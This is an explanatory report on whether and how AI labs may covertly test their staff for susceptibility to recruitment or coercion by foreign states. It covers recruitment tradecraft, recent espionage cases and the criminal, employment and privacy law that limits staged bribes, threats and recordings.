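# Legal and ethical limits on testing whether AI lab staff can be recruited or coerced

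## How states recruit insiders and why AI labs would test their staff

Testing staff for recruitment and coercion means finding out how an organisation's employees would respond if an outside party, usually a foreign intelligence service, sought their help. Recruitment means persuading an insider to help through money, ideology, friendship, deception or another inducement. Coercion means using threats to get that help, including blackmail and threats to relatives. Ministries, armies and arms makers have faced both for generations. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have only begun hiring people to address the problem in the last few years.

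A company can test its network by paying specialists to attack it. The same reasoning supports testing employees, because a state that cannot break into the network can try to recruit or coerce the people who have access to it. But law and ethics restrict bribing employees, seducing them or threatening their families more than they restrict probing a server, and the tests that remain may tell an employer rather little. Judging how little requires some idea of what a real recruitment attempt looks like.

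### Insiders and what they hold

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. At a frontier AI lab, that includes the researchers who design models and the engineers who train them. It also includes executives and their assistants, security guards, contractors and the people who service the meeting rooms.

The most valuable single item a recruiter could get from lab staff is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In a study of how attackers could steal weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, pointed out that the weights embody all the data, computing power and technique that went into training. It added that a thief who knows the model's architecture needs only modest computing power to use them, free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. RAND put the weights of frontier models at terabytes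 in size and expected them to grow, which makes a copy easier to notice on its way out. Few employees need to read the full set for their work.

RAND observed that a model's architecture is a far smaller piece of information than its weights, that many more people need to know it, and that an engineer can leave with it memorized. A recruiter who wants research methods may therefore need only conversations with a talkative employee, without any files. Executives' conversations are also valuable because they cover what the company plans to build, what it has told governments and whom it is negotiating with. Someone with no access to weights or code can still hear those conversations by being in the room.

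RAND listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get at weights, in nine categories. One category, human intelligence, consists of routes that run through people:

- bribes and cooperation
- extortion
- candidate placement, in which the attacker gets its own person hired
- organisational leverage, meaning pressure on the organisation as a whole
- access that the organisation has itself approved

Some of RAND's other categories of attack also involve people. It filed social engineering (tricking staff into giving up their credentials) under stolen credentials, and put eavesdropping, planted portable devices and vendors with access to information under still other headings. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts disagreed more widely about how feasible the human routes were than about ordinary hacking, but they generally agreed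 that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort. This is informed judgement and doesn't measure how often employees give in to recruitment or coercion.

### How an approach unfolds

Public writing on counterintelligence, the work of detecting and thwarting foreign spies, usually describes recruitment as a cycle with five or six stages. The order is nearly the same in every account, though the names of the stages vary slightly.

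Recruitment begins with spotting, in which an intelligence officer looks for people who have access to what the state wants, or are likely to have it later. For AI researchers, much of this is desk work, because they publish under their own names, speak at conferences and list their employers on professional networking sites. The officer often works through someone else, such as an academic, an investor or a headhunter, who has a natural reason to know the field and may not realise they are dealing with an intelligence officer.

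Next, the officer assesses what the person wants, resents and fears, looking for things such as debts, a promotion that went to a colleague, a sick parent, strong political views or vanity. The officer also assesses whether the person would immediately report an approach to the security department.

Cultivation is the longest stage. The officer or intermediary builds a relationship that has an innocent explanation. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports the view of Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, that an approach rarely opens with a request for company secrets. It may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. O'Neill's warning signs are mild: a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement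 to keep things quiet. At this stage the recruiter typically offers a small paid task that breaks no rule, such as a short report on public developments in the field, and then asks for slightly more. By the time anything improper comes up, the employee is used to being paid and to not mentioning it at work.

The recruiter then makes the request, which professionals call the pitch. Sometimes it is explicit, but often the earlier steps have been so gradual that the employee could not say when consulting became espionage. The recruiter may also pose as a competitor, a consultancy or a representative of a friendlier country, so that the employee agrees without knowing who is really behind the request.

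The last stage is holding, in which the officer keeps the employee cooperating. Continued payments and friendship are often enough. But an employee who has handed over one confidential document has usually broken a contract and perhaps the criminal law, and the officer has proof of it. If the employee tries to stop, the officer can threaten exposure. Someone who came in for money can thus stay out of fear, so a single case can involve both recruitment and coercion, even though the two are distinct on paper.

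This process is long, and a test that only sends employees a stranger's offer of money for secrets skips its earlier stages. An employee who would report that message within the hour might respond differently to the same request from a friend of eighteen months.

### The levers

Intelligence professionals sort the reasons people agree into four groups, with the acronym MICE: money, ideology, coercion (some say compromise) and ego.

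Money includes cash, consulting fees, equity in a start-up, a well-paid job abroad or the settling of a debt. Ideology is any conviction that makes helping seem right, such as patriotism towards a country of birth or, for an AI researcher, the belief that no single company or nation should control the technology. Ego covers the wish to be important, to hold a title, to have one's talent recognised, or to get even with an employer who failed to recognise it. Coercion is the threat of harm to a person's reputation, liberty, livelihood or family. Most cases mix these, and people often credit themselves with a nobler motive than the one they acted on. Friendship and romance are better understood as ways of getting close enough to someone to use one of the four, although affection alone can be enough to recruit someone.

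Pressure through relatives abroad needs separate treatment from blackmail because it doesn't depend on a secret. A blackmailer has to know about something shameful or illegal the target has done, and the target can in principle end the threat by confessing. A state can put pressure on any employee whose parents, siblings or cousins live within its borders, because it controls their passports, their permission to travel, perhaps their jobs and pensions, and ultimately their freedom. It can do this without stating a threat. An official can visit the parents and ask politely how their daughter is getting on in California, and she may hear of the visit from her mother before any recruiter contacts her.

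An employee whom a state coerces by threatening her family abroad has nothing to confess, and telling her employer may make things worse for the family if the state finds out. The lab can move her to another project or find her a lawyer, but it cannot protect people in another country. Whether she becomes a target depends mostly on where her relatives live and little on her own honesty or discretion. Her exposure is therefore hard to judge from her conduct, and employees can easily come under suspicion merely because of their origins.

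### Three cases

Three cases became prominent in 2026. They differ in how much prosecutors have proved, and one concerns a chip maker instead of a lab.

Abdulrahman Alfozan is a Saudi national who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company's staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. The company concluded that somebody had installed it two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with government. Camera footage allegedly showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. FBI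 agents arrested him on 9 October. He faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The recorder's contents were encrypted, so it remains unclear what, if anything, it captured. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

In a memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in custody, prosecutors alleged that he exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in the kingdom (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal allegedly wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan answered "100". Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly replied that he would wait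 until his stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and investigators found a note headed "Riyadh tasks" that included finding an apartment there and a job for his wife.

His lawyers said there was no evidence that he had spied for Saudi Arabia, that anyone could work in the room, and that the electronics at his home were for household projects, including a smart litter box, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which drew on WIRED's reporting. His wife's departure after the arrest shows how hard family ties are to interpret. Prosecutors alleged that the Saudi government had bought tickets for her and the couple's infant son, but lawyers on both sides said she had left earlier, on a flight booked by her sister's husband, who works for the Saudi navy. The defence said the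 brother-in-law had acted in a private capacity and that she had gone to renew her visa.

Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held because he was troubled by a Saudi consulate's offer to help fund his bail. On 24 November he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with Alfozan to pay half and three long-standing friends to guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or was an unregistered Saudi agent, according to a CNBC report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not finished. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge granted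 bail because there was insufficient evidence that Alfozan had spied for the Saudi government.

If the prosecution's account is right, the inducements were a job (money and ego) and an appeal to national loyalty (ideology). But the messages quoted in the press concern a career move, and trying to hire an engineer is not a crime. Nobody has shown publicly that the royal, or anyone else, asked for a recording. OpenAI was paying Alfozan a salary of $385,000, with a profit-sharing package of $2.2 million. On the prosecutors' account, that package kept him at the company for a time but did not remove the security risk.

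**Linwei Ding**, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019, is the only one of the three who has been convicted. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at trial showed that he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and the department's description does not mention model weights.

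In the original charges, described in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors dated the first upload to 21 May 2022 and said that on about 13 June the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer. He later spent five months in China and joined meetings to raise money for the company, where investors heard that he owned a fifth of its stock. By May 2023 he had founded his own company. He allegedly got past Google's leak-detection software by pasting source files into a notes application and converting the notes to PDF. A colleague allegedly scanned his badge at a Google entrance while he was in China.

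In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because that proof was lacking, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the tradecraft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

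On 1 September, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported $25,000. Ding is appealing, but in October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

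Money and ego, in the form of equity and a title, fit the facts of Ding's case. It is harder to tell whether ideology played a part. He applied for a Shanghai government talent programme and wrote of helping China match the international level in computing infrastructure, but applicants for public money tend to write that way. The record shows no recruiter from the state. A company courted him, and he approached the government programme himself. Counterintelligence officers have long known of such volunteers, and a test in which somebody poses as a recruiter might not find them.

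In early November 2026, [executive], the co-founder and then chief executive of [AI chip maker], admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Ma relayed reports that those officials believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited the woman, an executive at [company], and that surveillance had shown her passing information to Beijing. China denied any espionage. The chip maker's board opened an investigation but did not think that company secrets or national security had suffered.

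By 14 November, when Ma wrote, Huang had lost the post of chief executive because of the scandal. US intelligence agencies had warned about the relationship, but Huang had kept access to President Trump and senior officials.

If the suspicion is correct, this was a honey trap, meaning cultivation through romance. The public accounts describe no payment and no threat. A secret affair creates material for blackmail, but no one has pointed to more than that possibility, and Huang's public admission removed most of it. The case shows that the person at risk may outrank everyone whose job is to raise the alarm. As O'Neill said of executives, they may be too attached to listen by the time a security professional speaks up.

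None of the three cases shows proven coercion, and in none has a court found that a state recruited the person concerned. This offers little reassurance, because employees who act under threat have strong reasons to keep quiet, especially if disclosure would endanger their relatives. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states they knew of had never become public. Three cases that happened to become public cannot show which methods states use most, and they provide no information about employees who were approached and refused.

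### How the labs responded

The labs have reacted mainly by hiring. Ma reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. They show that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries at such companies run from $200,000 to $500,000. The hiring counts are not adjusted for how fast the companies were growing, and a job title doesn't show how much of the work consists of watching for recruiters.

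According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles, while Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. Meta staff from outside the company's Superintelligence Lab cannot enter the lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

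In the document it filed with the US securities regulator before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join. Companies list such risks generously, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that anyone has yet pressured an employee. Anthropic's statement about applicants carries more weight because it reports that people seeking jobs under false identities had already targeted the company. Anthropic expected more of them. RAND calls this route candidate placement.

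These measures, like the security commitments that labs publish, show what a company is doing about the problem. They don't measure its employees' susceptibility, which is the chance that a given person would yield to a given approach in given circumstances. A board that has paid for thirty investigators and a set of turnstiles still does not know whether an engineer, deciding alone, would resist when a friend from a conference asks for a favour, or when the engineer's mother phones about a visit from an official.

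## What authorised attackers may and may not do to employees

A red team is a group of specialists whom a company pays to attack its network or premises. Without the company's permission, their work would be a crime. If a lab hired a red team to pose as recruiters, the scope of the lab's permission would determine which of a recruiter's methods they could copy.

### How an organisation authorises an attack on itself

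Some of the most detailed public rules come from banking, where central banks oversee such tests. The European Union's model is the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which puts a small control team of the tested bank's own staff in charge of the exercise. The staff who defend the bank learn of the test only after it ends.

The control team first writes down which functions and systems the testers may attack, and the bank's management body approves this scope. An outside intelligence firm then works out who would plausibly attack this bank and how. The testers turn that into a plan, which the control team and a test manager from the supervising authority must both approve. The plan includes rules of engagement, which cover the methods the testers may and may not use and whom they call when something goes wrong. The attack lasts at least twelve weeks, with weekly meetings,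 and the control team can stop it at any point.

Testers who enter buildings usually also carry a letter of authority, a signed page naming officials whom a guard or police officer can ring. The letter is valid only if the signatory has the right to give permission. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouses. One night in September, Coalfire testers Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn got into the Dallas County courthouse, set off the alarm and showed their letter to the deputies who came. The deputies checked it by telephone and seemed satisfied. The sheriff then arrived and had both men arrested, taking the view that the building belonged to the county and the state had no power to authorise a break-in.

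Prosecutors charged the two testers with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020. The testers sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. The dispute was only about who could authorise them to enter a building. A lab that rents part of an office tower, or keeps its models in another company's data centre, could face the same question.

### Whose consent counts

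When testers attack computers, the owner's permission protects them legally because the offences require access to be unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access "without authorization", and the UK's Computer Misuse Act punishes "unauthorised" access. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, which governs the British counterpart of TIBER-EU, requires testers to get permission for the systems in scope so that they don't breach the Computer Misuse Act.

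Presumably, an employer can consent to attacks on its own systems and premises, but not to wrongs done to its employees as persons. The ECB seems to assume something similar. Its list of activities that need legal review includes placing people inside the bank "under various guises" and staging ruses by email, telephone and in person. The ECB adds that the bank's consent will mitigate "many" of the legal concerns, suggesting that some would remain.

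The inference is a good rule of thumb, but it needs two corrections. Bribery is partly a wrong against the employer, so the employer's consent can matter a great deal. Whether a threat is an offence depends largely on what the tester intended. An employer cannot waive that offence on an employee's behalf, but its written instructions may help to prove that the tester did not intend extortion.

This section discusses the law of the United States, California (where several leading labs have their headquarters) and England. Privacy and employment law add further limits.

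### Blackmail and threats

Two federal provisions cover the typical blackmail letter. 18 U.S.C. 873 makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to demand "any money or other valuable thing" by threatening to report someone's violation of federal law. Section 875(d) sets a maximum of two years for anyone who, "with intent to extort", sends a threat across state or national borders to injure a person's property or reputation, or to accuse a person of a crime. Neither provision makes an exception for a threat that the victim's employer has approved.

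A tester charged under section 875(d) would argue that he had no intent to extort. He would say that he wanted to see how the employee answered and had no use for the files he demanded, which belonged to the client who had sent him. This argument is serious but appears to be untested in court.

The argument is weaker for a threat of violence. Section 875(c) covers any threat to injure another person, with or without a demand, and carries up to five years in prison. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted that a sender has the necessary state of mind if he knows the recipient will take the message as a threat. A simulated threat against a researcher's parents is useful as a test only if the researcher believes it, so the tester's knowledge that nobody will hurt the parents is a poor defence.

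Section 518 of California's Penal Code defines extortion as obtaining property or other consideration from another person through "a wrongful use of force or fear". Under section 519, the threats that count include injuring the victim or a third person, exposing a secret, accusing a relative of a crime and reporting somebody's immigration status. These are close to the threats a hostile intelligence service would use on a foreign researcher. Attempted extortion is also a crime, so an employee's refusal would not be a defence for the tester.

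The English offence leaves a tester more room. Section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an "unwarranted demand with menaces", made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss, and sets a maximum sentence of fourteen years. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to back it up. A tester with a signed contract might honestly believe both. Gain and loss cover only money or other property, and an English court held in *Oxford v Moss* (1979) that confidential information is not property that can be stolen. A staged demand for a password or a research secret might therefore fall outside the section, while one for a laptop might not, but lawyers would probably be reluctant to approve either.

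### Bribes

In California, the employer's consent may determine whether a fake bribe is a crime. Section 641.3 of the Penal Code makes it a crime for an employee to take money from an outsider "corruptly and without the knowledge or consent of the employer" in return for using his or her position for the outsider's benefit. Anyone who offers the money under the same circumstances is also guilty. "Corruptly" means with specific intent to injure or defraud an employer or a competitor. The section doesn't apply to bribes of $250 or less.

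A tester who offers a bribe at the lab's request does not commit commercial bribery as the offence is worded, because the lab knows about the offer and consents to it, and the tester does not intend to injure the lab. An employee who accepts believes the lab does not know, so a prosecutor might try to charge an attempt, although dismissal is more likely. It is also unclear how senior the person who consents must be. A security manager who runs a sting without telling the general counsel may not count as "the employer", so written approval from the lab's top management, dated before the offer, would matter if anyone complained.

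The UK Bribery Act 2010 has no such clause. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by offering an advantage to induce somebody to perform a function "improperly", which broadly means in breach of an expectation of good faith, impartiality or trust. A tester can say that he intends no breach, because whatever the employee hands over goes straight back to her employer. The prosecution can answer that he was still trying to get her to betray her employer. Section 13 gives a defence to the intelligence services and to the armed forces on active service, but private testers have nothing comparable. In practice a charge looks unlikely, since a prosecution under the Act in England and Wales needs the consent of a senior prosecutor, but this gives testers less assurance than the California wording does.

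### Recordings, private accounts and relatives

A recruiter's pitch is usually spoken, so a tester would want to record the reply. Federal law (18 U.S.C. 2511) allows a private person to record a conversation if he takes part in it or one participant has agreed beforehand, unless his purpose is to commit a crime or a tort. Section 632 of California's Penal Code requires the consent of all parties to record a confidential communication. A tester who recorded an engineer's answer in a San Francisco bar without the engineer's consent could therefore commit an offence even if the staged offer was lawful. Without a recording, the tester would have only his own notes, which the engineer could dispute.

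The listening device found at OpenAI in September 2026 helps to show a limit on what an employer can authorise. A company may allow testers to enter its boardroom covertly and leave a dummy recorder behind the television to see how long it stays there. It cannot authorise a working recorder on its own, because federal law requires the consent of at least one person in the conversation, and owning the room does not make the company one of them.

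For a similar reason, testers may not access an employee's private accounts, though they may generally send messages to them. Real recruiters like to use personal email, messaging apps and dating sites, partly because employers can't see them. Only the account holder or the service provider can authorise access, even if the employee uses the account to talk about work. Testers who find an employee's leaked password may try it on the lab's own systems if the lab has agreed, but not on the employee's private mailbox.

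Employees' relatives have signed no agreement with the lab and have no obligations to it. A single polite message to an engineer's brother is probably not a crime, but repeated contact can become harassment, and a threat delivered through the brother is still a threat. If the relatives live abroad, their country's law also applies. A tester who asks them about a daughter's work at an American AI company might attract the attention of the intelligence service he is imitating, and the lab's permission does not reduce that risk.

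### Distress

Conduct that breaks no criminal statute can still lead to a lawsuit. In most American states, including California, a person is liable for intentionally or recklessly causing severe emotional distress by extreme and outrageous conduct. English law has a narrower version of this rule, which dates from *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897). In that case, a man told a woman that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. She suffered a violent nervous shock and won damages, even though the man had meant it only as a practical joke.

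A tester who falsely told an employee that the police had detained her mother would be in much the same position. A jury is unlikely to find a staged job offer outrageous, but it might find months of feigned friendship or romance outrageous, particularly if the tester knew the employee was already vulnerable. California generally sends claims for distress caused by ordinary workplace conduct to its workers' compensation system, which limits what an employee can win from the employer. It is doubtful that a court would treat a staged blackmail attempt as ordinary workplace conduct, and the limit may not protect an outside testing firm, since the firm isn't the employer.

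| Lever | Whose consent matters | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the lab's systems or premises | The lab, plus any landlord, host or other owner | Lawful with written permission from the right party |
| Staged bribe, California | The lab | Probably lawful if a senior official approved it beforehand |
| Staged bribe, UK | The Act gives the employer's consent no express role | Uncertain, though prosecution seems unlikely |
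| Staged threat to expose a secret | The employee | Probably criminal in the US, arguable in England |
| Staged threat of violence, to the employee or a relative | The person who receives the threat | Almost certainly criminal in the US |
| Recording a confidential talk, California | Everyone taking part | Unlawful without it |
| Live listening device in a meeting room | At least one speaker under federal law, all of them in California | Unlawful on the lab's permission alone |
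| Entry into a private account | The account holder or the provider | Unlawful without it |
| Contact with relatives | The relatives | Mild contact probably lawful; pressure or persistence risky |
| Conduct that causes severe distress | The employee | Civil liability if a court finds it outrageous |

Asking the employee for consent beforehand would solve most of these problems, but it would also warn her that an attractive stranger who approaches her may be a tester. A lab could ask all staff to agree in general terms to simulated approaches at some unspecified time. That might cover a staged job offer, but a clause in an employment contract is much less certain to cover simulated blackmail, because someone who signed it two years earlier would have no reason to think the threat was part of a test she had agreed to.

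### What the written rules forbid

Financial regulators' rules for testers are firmer than the statutes on some of these points. The 2018 edition of the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* said that banks' contracts with testers should list forbidden activities, including "blackmail; threatening or bribing employees". The 2025 edition keeps those words.

The newer list also reflects the difference between harm to the bank and harm to its people. It bans the destruction of equipment, the inclusion of systems outside the scope and the disclosure of results only when they are "unauthorised", and the bank could presumably authorise all three. It bans blackmail, threats and bribes without that qualifier, even though, in California at least, an employer's consent might make bribery lawful.

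Binding EU law is less explicit. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to undergo such tests, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed requirements. Its recitals describe covert tests in which testers "exploit" staff through social engineering, within ethical and legal boundaries. Article 7 prohibits five activities: unauthorised destruction of equipment, uncontrolled modification of information and systems, deliberate disruption of critical functions, unauthorised attacks on systems outside the scope, and unauthorised disclosure of results. These match the first five items on the ECB's 2025 list. Article 7 omits the remaining items, which are blackmail and threatening or bribing employees.

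The omission does not amount to permission, because the criminal law still applies and the regulation requires every test plan to set "ethical boundaries for social engineering". It also requires firms to account for the risk that they will lose the official attestation that the test was valid because of unethical conduct. But the people who write and approve the plan decide what the boundaries are. A December 2023 draft of the requirement, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Annex IV Content of the red team test plan* (2023), would also have required testers to explain how they would safeguard the privacy of those involved. The final regulation omits that wording, but the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) retains it.

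The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), runs a related scheme, and its *ART Red Team Guide* (2026) strictly forbids "extorting, kidnapping, threatening or bribing employees". It also forbids testers to use the names, logos or other identifying details of real people and companies without the holder's consent. A tester could invent a consultancy but could not pose as a known headhunter or a real professor without that consent, which rules out some of the most convincing disguises. Each institution's control team decides the remaining ethical limits.

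Another of DNB's rules would be hard to follow in a simulated espionage approach. The control team must suspend the test if the defenders are about to call in the police or an intelligence agency, because the authorities should not spend time on an exercise. In a network attack, the control team can usually see this coming because its members sit at the top of the chain through which alarms are escalated. But an engineer who thinks a foreign spy has approached her may, quite rightly, call the FBI without telling the lab, which would then find out only when agents arrived.

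Britain's scheme states its limits more generally. Under the Bank of England's guide, testers may have to drop some scenarios "for ethical or legal reasons", but every test should still consider a malicious insider. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that such scenarios test controls inside the network, where defences may be thinner. Testers do not need to corrupt an employee to simulate an insider, because they can use an agreed account and level of access. They should also consider bringing in staff and using real user profiles and live devices.

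CBEST also binds testing firms to the professional codes of CREST, a membership and accreditation body for the security industry. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024), for companies, calls on them to respect the rights of everyone their operations affect, which plainly includes the client's employees. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2025), for individuals, holds consultants to the intention of a code as well as its letter, so a tester could not safely rely on a gap in the wording. The Cyber Scheme, another body that certifies testers, requires them in its *Code of Conduct* to stay within the law at all times and to report attempted bribery and signs of extortion. These broad duties would give a complaints panel grounds to discipline a tester who blackmailed somebody, but they offer little help in deciding whether a staged job offer goes too far.

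None of these financial rules binds an AI lab, although the ECB invites organisations in any sector to use its framework. A lab could copy the list of forbidden acts into its own contracts, and a reputable testing firm would probably insist on a similar list.

When time, skill or ethics stops testers in these schemes from taking the next step, the standard solution is a "leg-up", in which the control team gives them something a real attacker could have obtained, such as a password or a staff account. DNB expressly allows this for tasks that testers cannot carry out within the ethical limits of the exercise. In a recruitment test, the control team supplies the access a bribed engineer would have given, and the test resumes from there. The bank learns whether its controls would have caught a disloyal engineer, but not whether any of its engineers would have taken the bribe.

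## Employment and privacy law on covert tests of staff

To find out whether an engineer would take a bribe, a lab would need to test staff covertly, without their knowledge. Even where criminal law permits the staged offer, the employer has to justify deceiving its staff, recording how they reacted and perhaps dismissing someone over it. Employment and privacy law limit all three, and the limits differ widely between California, Britain, Germany and France, where large labs have staff. Courts have mostly dealt with hidden cameras, monitored messages and money planted in tills, so a lab planning to have a tester pose as a recruiter has to reason by analogy from those cases.

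### Secret monitoring under European human rights law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds states, including Britain, not companies. But a state breaches it if its courts fail to protect an employee against a private employer, so national judges apply its standards to companies too.

The first leading case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), concerned a man who had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to help his employer's clients. According to the American Society of International Law, the company told him in 2007 that it had monitored the account and found personal conversations with his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017) records a vote of eleven to six in his favour. He knew that the company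 banned private use of its equipment. But according to the Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, the Romanian courts had failed to establish whether the company had also warned him that it might monitor his messages.

In the second case, *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights sided with the employer, finding no violation of Article 8 by fourteen votes to three. A supermarket manager near Barcelona had found monthly losses that reached €24,614 in June 2009. He put visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. Within ten days the hidden cameras had filmed employees stealing goods and helping customers to steal. The company dismissed fourteen people, five of whom took their case to the Court.

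The judgment adapted the Bărbulescu criteria to cameras. National courts should consider:

- whether the employer gave clear notice beforehand
- how far the monitoring intruded, including where it took place, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for more intrusive methods
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
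- what happened to the employee as a result, and whether the employer kept to its stated purpose
- what safeguards the employee had, such as information to staff representatives or a way to complain

Notice is one of six criteria, but the court called the right to it fundamental and held that only an "overriding requirement" to protect significant public or private interests could excuse its absence. It also rejected the idea that the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing would justify hidden cameras. The supermarket reasonably suspected serious misconduct, had suffered large losses, and had signs that several employees were acting together.

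A lab that tests people at random has nothing comparable. It could argue that the theft of model weights would do far more damage than shoplifting, and that waiting for losses would defeat the purpose of testing. The phrase "overriding requirement" leaves room for that argument. A few messages also intrude less than a camera trained on a cashier all day. But the court said people can expect little privacy at a shop till, much in a closed office and most in a toilet or changing room. A researcher's personal messaging account is surely more like the closed office.

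The lab's best course is probably to tell all staff that simulated approaches happen, without saying when. In López Ribalda, the court accepted that employers may inform people "even if only in a general manner". Such a notice would make the test only slightly less realistic, because staff at a frontier lab should expect real recruiters anyway.

Another difference, which is harder to remove, is that the supermarket's employees stole without encouragement, whereas a tester who offers money prompts the conduct he records. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the same court held that a man's trial was unfair because undercover police had incited his offence. The rule applies to criminal trials, but a dismissed researcher's lawyer would cite it.

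### Data protection and the problem with consent

A lab is processing personal data as soon as a tester records how a named researcher answered. In the European Union it must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in Britain with a national version of it. Both require the lab to have a lawful basis, which is one of six permitted grounds for using the data.

Consent is usually the wrong legal ground for covert tests of staff. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, explains that workers are likely to feel they cannot refuse their employer, so their agreement isn't freely given. Valid consent also has to be specific, and workers must be able to withdraw it without being penalised. Putting the monitoring in the employment contract doesn't solve the problem. In the ICO's example, an employer includes video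 surveillance in its contracts but still can't justify it, because less intrusive methods exist. Asking staff for blanket agreement to simulated approaches is therefore a useful way to notify them, but it gives the employer only weak permission to run the tests.

The remaining lawful ground for processing the data is legitimate interests, the most flexible one. The employer must show that it has a legitimate purpose and that the processing is necessary for it, and then weigh that purpose against the employee's interests. Protecting model weights easily meets the first requirement. Necessity is harder to show, because a lab can already learn a good deal from a leg-up test, which skips the recruitment. The ICO also warns that this ground may not suit monitoring that workers would not reasonably expect, or that some would probably object to if the employer explained it.

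The employer should write a data protection impact assessment before the test starts, setting out the test's purpose, the risks to staff and the steps that reduce them. The ICO requires an assessment where the risk is high and for all covert monitoring. It also expects employers to ask workers or their representatives for their views unless there is a good reason not to. If the employer cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead.

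A tester who copied a real intelligence officer would begin by looking into an employee's political opinions, ethnic origin, health, sex life and union membership, because recruiters usually exploit these details. This data is specially protected, so the employer needs a second legal condition as well as a lawful basis to use it. A test that offers paid work is therefore much easier to justify than one that appeals to a researcher's politics, even though a state may find the political appeal more effective.

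The ICO expects covert monitoring to be justifiable only in exceptional circumstances, where the employer has grounds to suspect crime or gross misconduct and warning staff would make it harder to detect. Senior management must authorise the monitoring, which must be narrowly targeted and as short as possible. It should not usually capture communications that workers reasonably expect to be private, such as personal email. If the employer uses a private investigator, the contract must require the investigator to follow the same rules.

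Read literally, these conditions rule out random covert tests. A lab might argue that a programme it has announced to all staff isn't covert just because they don't know the date, and most simulated phishing relies on that argument. But the ICO defines covert monitoring as monitoring designed to keep workers unaware that it is happening, and a fake recruiter keeps the employee unaware during the conversation. The guidance covers watching employees and does not address approaches staged as tests, so the question remains open.

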